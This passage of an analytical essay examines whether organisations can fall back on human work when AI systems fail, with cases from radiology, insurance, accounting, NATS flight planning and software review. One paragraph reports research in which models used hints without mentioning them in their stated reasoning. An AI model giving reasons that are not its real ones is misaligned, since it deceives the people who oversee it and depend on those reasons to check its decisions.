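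In the simplest version of their model, with one radiologist and no emergencies, the average wait before reading is

W = T·ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here T is the average time to read a scan and ρ is the fraction of the radiologist's time that the arriving scans fill. With invented figures of T = 10 minutes and ρ = 0.8, the average wait is 10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40 minutes.

Now suppose 10% of scans show disease, and triage software flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones. It flags 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of all scans. In the model, the radiologist interrupts other reading whenever a flagged scan arrives, so flagged scans wait only for one another. They fill 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.144 of the radiologist's time, and their average wait is 10 × 0.144 / 0.856, or about 1.7 minutes. The total amount of reading hasn't changed, so the average wait over all scans is still 40 minutes, and unflagged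 scans wait about 48 minutes on average.

If the software fails, every scan waits 40 minutes again. That is a real loss for patients with disease, whose scans had been waiting about six minutes on average, including those the software missed. But the radiologist is already at work, knows how to read scans in order of arrival, and reads as many an hour as before. Of the four conditions for a fallback, only time is in doubt, because a patient with a bleeding brain may not have 40 minutes. A doctor who suspects a bleed can still ask for an immediate reading.

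Real waits can be much longer than in this example. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, describes a deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding inside the skull fell from 512 minutes to 19. A hospital that lost such a system would return to a way of working that it once accepted but might now find hard to tolerate. Thompson and colleagues also found that triage software saves more time in busy, short-staffed departments, so those departments would lose the most when it failed. In the worked example, if the radiologist were busy only half the time, scans would wait just 10 minutes without any software.

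Patients whose disease the software misses are the exception, because their scans wait 48 minutes when it is running and 40 minutes when it is not. The 2026 review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* lists how to handle such cases as an open question. It also summarises an analysis of 38 studies in which software that reordered the list cut turnaround time by 43.7%, while software that only displayed an alert cut it by 7.6%. Tools that change the work more also cause a larger delay when they stop.

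### When an aid becomes a replacement

A hospital can turn an AI aid into a replacement without changing the software. At Changi General Hospital in Singapore, eight radiologists first reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays with AI setting the order and drafting the reports. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) found that the median time to report an X-ray fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, and average turnaround, counted from the start of a reporting session, from 876 minutes to 82.

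Reordering alone can't lower the average that much, because it only moves waiting time from one patient to another. Sridharan and colleagues attribute the improvement across all categories, including normal X-rays, to faster reporting. The readers had seen the X-rays before, and turnaround within a session isn't the same as a patient's wait, so a hospital shouldn't expect a tenfold gain in practice. Still, the first session comes close to measuring the degraded mode, since the same people did the same work without the AI.

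The radiologists were still exercising judgment in the second session, removing at least one of the AI's suggested findings in 46.7% of cases. As long as the hospital employs as many of them as before, losing the AI would only slow reporting. But the hospital reported 145,063 chest X-rays in the year to April 2024. That is about 4,800 hours of reporting at two minutes each, or about 1,300 at 32 seconds. These totals are rough because they treat medians as averages. If managers kept only enough radiologists for 1,300 hours, the hospital could still have reading in order of arrival as its fallback method, but not enough staff to carry it out.

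People still decide insurance claims at Allianz Partners, according to PYMNTS, so staff who lose the AI can in principle go back to taking days to process them. Some insurers automate the decision as well. A Japanese blog post by the consultancy Cognizant, *保険業界の羅針盤* (roughly, "A compass for the insurance industry"), describes how the American insurer Lemonade uses a system called AI Jim to process legitimate claims within seconds. An insurer that had always worked this way would have no earlier claims department to go back to, so it would have to design any human fallback.

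Legal research is more open-ended. A lawyer looking for past cases that bear on a dispute has no complete list of search terms and no signal that the search is finished, and may learn only from the judge's ruling whether the argument was good. If an AI tool supplies the cases, the lawyer can look up each one to see whether it exists and supports the point. Omissions are harder to check, because the only way to find a missing case is to repeat the search. But lawyers searched databases long before generative AI, and those who learned that method can go back to it. Legal research therefore has a degraded mode when AI is used as an aid, even though the task is nearly all judgment. Going back becomes difficult if a firm begins to price its work on the assumption that research takes ten minutes.

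Programmers use AI in all three ways. A programmer who accepts suggestions while typing is using an aid, and can type without it. When an AI agent writes whole changes and the programmer only approves them, the AI has replaced a process the programmer used to run. The programmer can feasibly go back to writing changes if they know the code, but this is doubtful if the agent wrote most of it. Gene Kim's indexing system did new work. Nobody had indexed his screenshots and recordings by hand, so there was no older process to resume.

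When AI does work that nobody did before, losing it is harmless at first, since the organisation managed without it. The loss becomes harmful once other things depend on that work. A bank that starts offering loans within a minute because a model can assess them has never had a manual version of that service. If the model fails, the bank can offer slower loans, but a shop that arranges credit at the till can't ask its customers to wait days for a decision.

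| Case | How open-ended the task is | Typical use of AI | What people can do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering radiology scans | Low: one kind of input, one kind of action | Aid | Read in order of arrival |
| Insurance claims | Mixed: many standard claims, some disputed | Aid or replacement | Decide more slowly, if enough handlers remain |
| Legal research | High: no fixed search, no clear end | Aid | Search the databases themselves |
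| Software changes | High, though tests settle part of the question | All three | Edit code they understand |

Legal research has a better fallback than its place on Rasmussen's scale would suggest, and a largely routine claims service can have a worse one. Premise 2 is therefore true of some AI work, but it gives the conclusion little support.

### Routine work and accelerators

Defenders of AI in offices often reply that it takes over only routine work. The Tribune's *AI could cut cost of running insurance by eliminating repetitive work* reports this view from Get Covered, an insurance technology firm. The firm says AI handles tasks such as organising claims documents and answering standard questions, and automates up to 80% of repetitive customer contacts, while people keep the decisions that require judgment. Get Covered has an interest in describing the technology as unthreatening, but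 the description is plausible for many insurers. If it is correct, premise 2 is false for much of what they delegate.

But the firm's list of routine work also includes using AI assistants to consolidate information and recommend next steps, so that underwriters needn't go through dozens of documents. Deciding which facts in those documents matter is a large part of an underwriter's judgment. An underwriter who works from the summary still signs the decision, but has handed over the part of the task with open-ended inputs.

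This affects how easily the underwriter could take over. Bainbridge observed that process operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift began, to build up a picture of the plant's current state, which they would need for their decisions. Someone who has read only a summary of a case, rather than the file, has to build a similar picture before continuing by hand. Bainbridge also warned that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder.

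Vendors are selling AI for non-routine work. Cognizant says, in a post that is in effect marketing, that older claims tools handled standard steps by fixed rules and passed anything unusual to a person. The newer systems are supposed to handle exceptions too, such as a customer who sends a video when the insurer asked for photographs. Insurers who buy them for this purpose are delegating judgment, whether or not the systems handle exceptions well.

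Routine work can also be hard to take back for reasons unrelated to judgment. If software answers 80% of repetitive contacts and staff answer the other 20%, losing the software leaves staff with five times as many to answer.

Another reply is that AI merely speeds up work that would continue without it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping outages of about two to three hours in early September 2026. In ITPro's subsequent article *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, argued that AI is still usually an accelerator and not a core component of how applications function. Most deployments would then be aids that leave the degraded mode intact. Yu's description probably fits the typical firm today.

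Yu also told ITPro that organisations intending to rely deeply on AI currently have few options for keeping the service going, and recommended that they plan to switch between several models. The argument concerns these organisations, and whether they have a fallback doesn't depend on how many of them there are. A firm can also join this group gradually. Once an insurer that used to take days has promised its customers an answer in minutes, going back to days breaks the promise, even though the method and the staff are the same.

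### Improvisation

People don't always need a prepared method, because they can invent one. *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, describes how operators facing a completely new failure work out what to do as they go and change the system until it works again. The post connects this with "graceful extensibility", a term from David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how organisations cope with surprise. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016), a chapter of a resource guide on resilience, defines the term as a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when surprising events challenge its limits. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse in performance when events push a system past those limits.

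If people improvise well, the lack of a procedure matters less than the argument assumes. Hospital emergency departments, one of Woods's examples, change how they work as patient numbers rise, including after disasters with mass casualties. The thirteen crews from Air France and other airlines who lost their speed readings and didn't use the procedure also managed by falling back on ordinary flying. Knowledge workers whose AI fails would presumably improvise too, by phoning a former colleague, dealing with the urgent cases and making up a rough form for the rest.

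Woods's work only partly supports this, because he treats the capacity to adapt as something that can run out. He calls the limit saturation, when current demands have used up all of a unit's room for manoeuvre. An emergency department copes with a surge by calling in staff, clearing beds and postponing minor cases, but once it has done all of that, nobody is free to treat the next patient. Woods (2018) writes that the ability to change a plan "has to be there in advance of adapting". A claims department with ten experienced handlers and some slack in their day may improvise through a week without AI. If the insurer kept only two handlers, both fully occupied with the hardest disputes, they would be saturated on the first morning.

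Improvising is also slow. It belongs to Rasmussen's knowledge-based level, where people have to understand the system well enough to form a goal and test plans. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective when they have to hurry. Improvisation is therefore most promising for work that can wait, such as legal research due next month, and least promising for urgent work, such as a payments queue.

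Woods argues that the people responsible for a system generally underestimate how brittle it is, because staff anticipate problems and fill the gaps before anyone else sees them. The service then looks reliable, and managers under pressure to produce more can cut the spare time and people that made it reliable. Employees who correct an AI system's small mistakes every day may therefore help persuade their employer that it needs fewer staff.

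## What procedure is left when AI has done the work

Suppose an insurer loses its claims model but still has enough experienced handlers with some spare time. They also need a way of doing the work, and Premise 3 holds that AI leaves them none. Whether that is true depends on what they can get from the failed system and how much of the firm's earlier way of working still exists.

### Reading a program and reading a model

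Older claims software often consists of rules that programmers wrote. One rule might pay any claim under £500 if the policy is more than 90 days old and the customer has made no other claim that year. If the software fails, a handler with a printout of the rules can apply them by hand. This can be miserable work, because a big program may contain thousands of rules that interact in ways nobody remembers, but the steps are there to read. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026), a paper on data analysis with language models, makes the same point about code that a model has written. An analyst can read the code, test it and correct it, whereas critics complain that nobody can trace a neural model's reasoning.

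A language model stores what it has learned as weights, billions of numbers set during training. It has no entry for burst pipes that a claims handler could look up. Researchers can trace parts of what happens inside a model, but they can't yet turn its weights into instructions for settling claims.

A fallback needs steps that a trained person can follow. A model's weights could be called a procedure, since a computer works through them step by step, but a person would be far too slow. In the simplest design, a model with 100 billion weights performs about 100 billion multiplications to produce each fragment of a word. At one multiplication a second, a person would need more than 3,000 years per fragment. A firm that rents its model through a supplier's interface doesn't hold the weights anyway.

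### Prompts, logs, past outputs and stated reasoning

The handlers can still search the material around the model, starting with the prompt, which is the firm's written instructions to it. A prompt might tell the model to read the claim, apply the policy wording, treat the customer fairly and pass on suspected fraud. An experienced handler could work from that, but a new recruit could not, because the model supplied the judgment about what fairness requires in a given case. Some firms also paste in whole policies, spending limits and worked examples, and such a prompt may contain most of a procedure. A firm can test how much of a procedure its prompt contains by giving it to a competent person who has never used the system and seeing how far they get without AI.

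Logs record which documents the system opened, which tools it used and what it sent to whom, but they rarely contain the reason for a choice or the options the system passed over. They can also be wrong, as when Gene Kim's logs listed the wrong model.

Past outputs are more promising, because a few thousand settled claims amount to a casebook. A handler with a flooded kitchen can look up earlier flooded kitchens, but she has to judge for herself which one resembles hers in the ways that matter. The casebook also contains the model's mistakes. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a paper on what AI systems leave behind in organisations that withdraw them, describes an experimental Amazon tool that scored job applicants from one to five stars. The tool had learned from ten years of hiring decisions, mostly in favour of men, and it marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". Recruiters who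 studied its scores in order to carry on without it would have learned the same bias.

The model's stated reasoning looks closest to a procedure because it lists steps in plain language, but those steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into questions for models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

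Whether a model's stated reason is its real one matters less for a fallback than for oversight. If the stated reason for refusing an insurance claim is that the policy excludes gradual leaks and the plumber found months of damage, a handler can check both facts and use the same reasoning on the next claim, however the model reached its decision. But if the real cause was something else, such as the customer's postcode, a handler who followed the stated reason would reach different decisions from the model's without knowing why.

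Knowing the reason for one decision also doesn't give someone a method for making the next. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, argue that reading a system's explanation is different from being able to rebuild its logic from first principles. They think people lose the second ability when an AI delivers finished results, because they no longer go through the intermediate steps where they would have stated an assumption or tried an awkward case. The paper presents no measurements to support this argument, but the distinction is familiar to anyone who has followed a proof in class and then failed to reproduce it at home.

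### Taking over half-done work

A claims model processes one case at a time, so its failure leaves a queue of untouched cases. AI agents also do jobs that last for weeks, and a failure can stop one partway through.

An AI agent might be moving a company's 900 supplier accounts from an old payment system to a new one when it stops, with 520 accounts marked as finished. It has written to dozens of suppliers about discrepancies, and some have not replied. In the first week it also decided to merge any two suppliers that shared a bank account, but never recorded this as a decision. The employee who takes over has to know which system now pays each supplier, or the company will pay some of them twice. She also has to know what the agent promised in its letters. If she doesn't discover the merging rule, she may treat the merged accounts as errors and split them again.

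Unlike a pilot who takes over from autothrust, the employee can't ignore what came before, because later steps depend on earlier choices. Say she needs 30 minutes to move an account by hand and 10 minutes to check one that the agent moved. Moving the remaining 380 accounts takes 190 hours, and checking the other 520 takes about 87. The total of about 277 hours is still less than the 450 she would need to start again. But if she can't tell what the agent did, then even though she can't unsend the letters, starting again may be the only safe course.

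People often hand over unfinished work. Nurses brief the next shift, and solicitors keep files so that colleagues can pick up their cases. An agent can keep such a file too, if someone tells it to and checks that it does. Kim recovered quickly only because Fable had drafted most of one. Unlike an agent, a human colleague who resigns usually works a notice period and can answer questions afterwards.

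### Why code doesn't carry its author's understanding

Software is no exception, according to Naur (1985), even though the finished product is itself a set of readable instructions. In *Programming as Theory Building*, he argued that the main product of programming is an understanding in the programmers' heads, and that the code and its documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows which part of the world each piece of code corresponds to, why the code is the way it is, and how to change it when the world changes.

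His main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a particular computer. One group had written a good one, and a second group set out to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different machine. The second group had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Several times they proposed major additions that would have wrecked the design, even though it already had facilities for what they wanted and the documents discussed those facilities at length. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without that advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but a mass of patches had made it useless.

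Naur calls a program dead when its team has broken up. It may keep running and giving useful results, and its death shows only when somebody asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. He thought it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the team's theory of the program from documents alone, and advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

That is too strong as a general rule. Programmers do take over code from strangers, slowly and with mistakes. Naur offers two cases from his own or his acquaintances' experience, but no measurements. He also concedes that new programmers nearly always know something of the original theory. His evidence supports the weaker claim that good documents and motivated readers are not enough to make changes safely.

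AI agents make possible something Naur didn't consider, a program whose theory no person ever held. If an agent writes an insurer's pricing software and staff only approve the changes, the program is dead in Naur's sense from the day they install it. If the agent then goes down, there is no immediate harm, because the pricing software keeps running. The problem appears when a tax changes and someone has to alter code that nobody on staff understands.

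### How the older procedure disappears

People who can recover nothing from the AI can still use the method that came before it, if that method still works after several years of small changes.

In the insurer's first year with the model, handlers still have the claims manual and the old form. Then, because the model can read free text, the firm lets customers describe the damage in their own words and drops the boxes the manual refers to. The policies change and nobody updates the manual. The licence for the old case-handling program lapses. The woman who used to settle disagreements between handlers retires, and the firm doesn't replace her because few disagreements are left. Each step is a sensible saving. Three years on, the manual is still on the shelf, but the form, the program and the colleague it refers to are gone.

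Frimpong argues that workflows and performance expectations adapt to an AI system, so an organisation that withdraws the system has difficulty returning to its earlier methods, and lost abilities don't come back by themselves. His account is conceptual, and he acknowledges that there is little evidence. The public record shows why Amazon dropped its hiring tool but contains no verified account of how its recruiters worked afterwards.

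### A firm that withdrew its accounting software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) describe one case in detail in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*. They studied a Finnish IT and accounting services firm of almost 1,000 people, which they call AccComp. Its accountants kept client companies' books, including records of fixed assets such as buildings, machines and cars. Accountants spread the cost of such an asset over the years it is used, which is called depreciation. In Finland, a company's accounts and its tax return may legitimately show different amounts of depreciation, and someone has to track the differences for years. Otherwise the books stop matching and the cause is hard to trace.

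AccComp bought specialised software for this. An accountant entered the asset and the planned depreciation, and the program calculated both sets of figures and produced a report laid out like the tax office's own form. It also anticipated questions that tax officials might ask. The accountants rarely opened the function that explained the program's logic. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a longer study of the same firm, dates the software's use from 2008 to 2015, but the earlier paper puts it at over a decade.

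In 2015 managers replaced the firm's fixed-asset software and its main accounting system with a single general package that did not handle fixed assets. Accountants then had to calculate depreciation in spreadsheets. Before the change they had asked for features in the new system, but they couldn't say what they needed. "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically," one told the researchers. Those planning the change mistook one function for a luxury and dropped it, though it allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax figures.

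Nobody made those allocations by hand either, because the accountants didn't know anyone had to. Months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask why balance sheets didn't match. By then, the employee whose job had been to keep up with the asset rules had left the firm, unhappy with the decision.

The researchers treat the case mainly as one of lost skill, which is partly right. One accountant had known the manual method and forgotten it. Another had never done the work before the software arrived, so she had no skill to lose. But the allocation was missing because no one knew about that required step any longer, and practicing the remaining steps would not have brought it back. That was a loss of procedure.

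The recovery was laborious. The accountants could still open old client records in the withdrawn program, so they compared its figures with their own and worked backwards to its method. They copied its tax report into a spreadsheet to use as a template. They read the tax law and the program's manual, asked colleagues in other departments, and worked through difficult cases together. Managers made them attend Chamber of Commerce courses. AccComp also hired consultants from the software's maker, who traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. The accountants then wrote their own manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, their skills were clearly improving.

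This evidence comes from one firm, and only three of the people interviewed for the 2018 paper had worked with both systems. It still counts against the unqualified form of premise 3, because people did rebuild a procedure after automation had removed it. But the old program applied fixed rules, so anyone comparing enough inputs and outputs could work out the calculation. Its maker could also send someone who understood those rules, whereas no supplier of a language model could send someone who understood how it reached an individual decision. Tax figures also have right answers, so the accountants could tell when they had the method right. Even with these advantages, the fallback came too late, since wrong figures had reached clients and the tax agency before anyone knew that a step was missing.

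### The professional as the method

A sceptic may reply that premise 3 requires something that never existed, because nobody ever wrote down how to judge a disputed claim or edit a novel. The method was what the trained professional knew how to do, so a firm that still employs one has lost nothing.

Polanyi's point that people know more than they can tell supports this reply, as does an argument of Ryle's that Naur repeats. If doing something intelligently meant following rules, one would need further rules for applying those rules well, and so on without end, so at some point a person just has to be good at it. AccComp's work fits the reply too. The law and the tax agency's guidance offered little practical help with depreciation, and accountants became competent by practice, so the method had been largely in their heads before the software came.

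The reply refutes premise 3 wherever the professionals learned the work without AI, they can still get the facts a case requires, and each case is independent of the others. An experienced loan officer with the applicant's papers in front of her needs no instructions from the model she replaces.

Having a trained professional take over fails for the supplier accounts, because a good bookkeeper still doesn't know what the agent promised. It also fails for work that no professional ever did, like Kim's index of his recordings, and it fails over time if the firm stops training people. Naur compared learning a program's theory to learning to write or to play an instrument, which a student does by practising under someone who already can. On that view, a firm always needs experienced people to teach new ones, and if it automates the trainees' share of the work, new people no longer learn to do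 it.

Professionals who supervise an AI may not be able to do its work when it fails. Lin and colleagues want them to keep enough understanding to notice contradictions and recognize cases that exceed the system's limits, but expressly do not require doctors to be able to diagnose without AI. That may be enough for oversight, but a hospital that has lost its AI needs doctors who can make the diagnosis.

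### Procedures that AI writes

The other, more practical reply is that a model able to do the work can also write down how to do it, as a runbook (instructions for operating or repairing a system), a set of decision rules, or ordinary code that runs without the model. Several groups tried this in 2026, and their results varied sharply by task.

*AUTO* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) recorded a language model doing office tasks and built small programs that reproduced its answers. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) had a model write code once, tested the code, and then ran it without the model. On 400 tasks that involved choosing the right software function and filling in its details, 384 programs worked, and the tests caught the other 16 before anyone used them. The paper also processed 5,680 scanned invoices, using fixed text patterns instead of the model. *From Stochastic Answers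 to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) asked a model for rules that predict which company founders will succeed, such as having attended a top-50 university and already sold a company or taken one public. It kept the rules that passed statistical tests and combined them in a simple formula.

| Task | Program without the model | Language model | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort support tickets | 40 of 40 answers match the model's | Sets the standard | Jaber and Jaber |
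| Route requests, with a quarter of the examples held back | 36 of 40 match | Sets the standard | Jaber and Jaber |
| Summarise tickets | 17 of 40 equivalent | Sets the standard | Jaber and Jaber |
| Read key fields on invoices | 20.3% correct | 80.0% correct | Trooskens and colleagues |
| Read line items on invoices | 59.7% correct | 74.5% correct | Trooskens and colleagues |
| Pick founders who succeed | 37.5% of picks succeed | 30.0% (GPT-4o) | Mahesh and colleagues |

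There are reasons to discount the good results somewhat. Jaber and Jaber work for the company that built the software, and several of the *Compiled AI* team also work for a company in this business. The perfect score on tickets measures how well a program reproduces the answers the researchers used to build it. In the routing test the program got four examples wrong, and if all four were among the ten or so held back, it got only about six of those right. The founder rules matched GPT-4o on a combined score that also penalises missed successes (25.0% against 25.7%), but Mahesh and colleagues selected the rules and tested the formula on the same 4,500 founders, which may have inflated its score.

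Even so, the pattern is plausible, because programs do well when the input arrives in fixed fields and the answer comes from a short list. Founder profiles were already structured records of degrees, jobs and company sales, so a line of code could check them. Programs are bad at writing free text and reading documents that vary. The fixed patterns found about 10% of customer names on the invoices and 9% of currency amounts. On summaries, a run on 20 tickets passed the researchers' threshold at 85%, but a run on 40 scored 42.5%, as one would expect if the program had stored answers instead of learning to summarise. Trooskens and colleagues would keep a model running for open-ended tasks whose steps have to be discovered along the way.

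A program can also fail without any sign. Jaber and Jaber's system checks whether a new input resembles earlier ones and sends unfamiliar inputs back to the model. When they set that check too loosely, the program mislabelled 48.9% of the answers it gave and reported no errors.

Some tasks that defeat a program are easy for people, though, such as finding the customer's name on an invoice. Trooskens and colleagues illustrate their method with a health insurer deciding whether to cover a drug. A model reads the patient's notes for a few facts, and then fixed code approves the request if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or has a body mass index of at least 30 and an earlier treatment has failed. Otherwise, the code refuses it. If the model were unavailable, a nurse could read the notes and apply the rule by hand. Dividing the work this way leaves a procedure behind because someone had to state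 the rule to build the system.

Stating the rule is also the hard part. Trooskens and colleagues list among their method's limits that users must be able to specify the work accurately. If nobody can, the model may still produce a confidently worded runbook, which the firm can judge only by having people follow it on real cases. The runbook is a new method, so the old model's accuracy doesn't carry over to it. Generated code can also be hard to follow. The code in *Compiled AI* averaged 23.8 on a standard count of the separate paths through a program, against 8 for code that people write.

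This reply therefore shows that AI can leave a procedure behind, at least for work with stable inputs and rules that someone can state. The procedure isn't a natural degraded mode, because somebody has to ask for it, test it and revise it whenever the work changes. The same is true of the fixed rules that some firms keep as an emergency backup. They also have to ask while the model is still available, and Kim had counted on having ten days to do so.

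## Volume beyond human capacity

An insurer that has kept its manual and its handlers may still fall behind when its AI system fails because, according to premise 4, AI handles more work than people can take over.

### How a backlog grows and clears

Let L be the rate at which work arrives, H the rate at which people can handle it, A the rate at which the AI system handles it once it is running again, and T the length of the outage. During the outage, unfinished work grows by L − H each day, so the backlog at the end is

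backlog = (L − H) × T

After the outage the system has to keep up with new arrivals as well as the old work. Only A − L of its capacity is left for catching up, so

time to clear = backlog / (A − L)

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day. Its staff can settle 200 a day, and its AI system can settle 1,500. If the system is down for three days, the backlog reaches (1,000 − 200) × 3 = 2,400 claims. Once restored, the system can settle 500 more claims a day than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another 4.8 days and the disruption lasts nearly eight days in total.

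To avoid any backlog, the insurer has to shed 80 per cent of its load during the outage (1 − H/L = 1 − 200/1,000 = 0.8).

Recovery time depends heavily on spare machine capacity. If the system could settle only 1,050 claims a day, it would need 48 days to clear the same backlog. An insurer that pays for just enough AI to cover its ordinary workload would be in that position. Staff can shorten the recovery by continuing to settle claims after the system returns. In the original example, this reduces it from 4.8 days to about 3.4.

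The same quantities determine the longest wait. If staff take claims in order of arrival, they spend the three days on the first 600, which came in during the first 0.6 of a day. The next claim waits 2.4 days, until the system is back, and no other claim waits longer. In general, the longest wait is T × (1 − H/L), as long as the restored system processes claims faster than they arrive.

These formulas assume that work arrives at a steady rate and that late work is still worth doing. Neither assumption held in the best-documented recent case, which didn't involve AI.

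### Flight plans by hand

NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over most of the UK, receives a flight plan for nearly every commercial flight that enters its airspace. Software at its Swanwick centre converts each plan into a form that controllers' systems can use. At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday, the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included two waypoints with the code DVL, one at Devil's Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in France. The software took the American one as the point where the flight would leave British airspace, which put the flight's exit before its entry. The software then shut down to avoid sending controllers bad data. The backup ran identical software on the same plan, so it shut down too. Both systems failed in less than 20 seconds.

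According to NATS's preliminary report (2023), its operating manual included fallback procedures for typing in flight plans by hand, and staff had trained in them. The work had been mostly manual until 2004, according to NATS's final report. Typing in a flight plan is also a bounded task, with a fixed format and a right answer.

When NATS's flight planning software failed, staff could not enter plans by hand fast enough to replace it. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, appointed a panel to investigate. Its *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reports that the software typically handled 700 to 800 plans an hour in a busy period, against about 60 by hand. At the higher figure, manual entry would leave 92.5 per cent of plans unprocessed (1 − 60/800). Swanwick had seven terminals for manual entry, so each could take roughly one plan every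 seven minutes. Staff normally used them only to correct the few plans that the software rejected, and NATS had provided terminals and trained people for that smaller job. NATS's other centre, at Prestwick, also had terminals, but nobody there was trained to enter a whole plan.

Firms often lose human capacity when they automate a task, because they usually keep only enough people to handle the exceptions.

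NATS had a buffer because its main system always stored the next four hours of flight data. But the stored data went out of date as aircraft changed speed, route or departure time, and staff had to type in those changes too. Airlines also tend to file more changes during a disruption as they look for ways around it. In the formula, L rose just after only H remained. NATS told the panel that, for this reason, it would have to restrict traffic after about two hours however much data it had stored.

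NATS capped traffic at 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. The last cap was half the number of flight plans that staff could type in an hour, because they spent much of their effort updating flights already in the air. Engineers restored automatic processing at 14:27, and NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

The fallback kept people safe, and neither NATS nor the panel found any safety incident that resulted from the failure. It worked much less well for running an airline network. On NATS's preliminary count, 5,592 flights operated that day, against a forecast of 7,536. The shortfall was about a quarter, far less than 92.5 per cent, because the stored data covered the first few hours and the fault lasted less than six hours. The CAA estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel put the total cost at £75 million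 to £100 million.

Which flights NATS dropped depended mostly on which ones it could stop. It could hold back aircraft that had not yet left airports in Europe and neighbouring regions, but it had to accept those already flying or coming from further away. Airlines cancelled only about 4 per cent of transatlantic flights. NATS staff exempted some individual flights, particularly those with a claim to priority.

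NATS estimated that matching even 80 per cent of the software's capacity by hand would take about 200 more staff, and it expected that so much typing would produce an unacceptable number of errors. The panel agreed that the extra staff weren't justified.

Southwest Airlines had a similar failure in December 2022, during a winter storm just before Christmas. The airline's crew-scheduling software could not keep up with the number of cancellations, so schedulers matched pilots and flight attendants to aircraft by hand. They knew how to do this, but each new cancellation put more people in the wrong city and undid matches they had just made. Southwest cancelled almost 17,000 flights, which stranded more than two million passengers by the US Department of Transportation's count. It recovered after running only about a third of its schedule for several days to get crews and aircraft back into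 position.

In both cases people had a procedure but could not keep up with the volume, just as the old telephone operators could not have. AI makes this problem more widespread only if it raises the volume of work that people used to keep up with.

### How large the gap is for AI work

The best measurements come from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

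If the company lost its AI tools and its developers went back to the earlier rate, it would have to shed 1 − 21.2/44.3, or 52 per cent, of the changes. That is a serious loss, but far smaller than the gap at Swanwick. The figure may also overstate what AI contributed. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.46, which would make the share 32 per cent. They also treat the company as an upper bound for the industry, because it had unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code, where the gains were largest.

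The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so counting changes understates the extra work. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its changes as AI-authored. For the reasons Naur gave, developers probably could not go straight back to making 21 changes a month in code they had mostly not written.

The gap in reviewing is more worrying, because total changes grew 3.1 times while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times, leaving each with about twice as many changes. Automated reviewers covered much of the difference. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to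 give, and the extra volume exceeded it.

Quality did not visibly decline. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-authored changes were no more likely to need a quick bug fix. But He and colleagues note that these measures miss many defects and can rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

Losing all of its AI could be easier for the company to manage than losing only the review tools. If the tools that write and review code fail together, the volume of new code falls along with the capacity to check it, and reviewers may cope. If only the review tools fail, AI keeps producing changes at full speed, and about a third of them reach the product without any review unless people review more.

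*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a less even pattern in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no trace of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate for changes that did show one was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared once the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The sharp fall was among the most automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators. The review rate for their changes was already down at about 50 per cent before AI agents came into use, and it then dropped below 30 per cent.

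Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, using up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Fable 5 at once. At its peak the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a full year.

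Sumner works for Anthropic, and the year is his own guess. Even if a team could do the work by hand in half that time, it would have finished only about 6 per cent of the job in the same 11 days. The change added more than a million lines. At 300 lines an hour, a generous pace for careful reading, one person would need over 3,300 hours to read them, or about two working years. Sumner relied mostly on a test suite with a million checks and on other copies of the model instructed to look for bugs.

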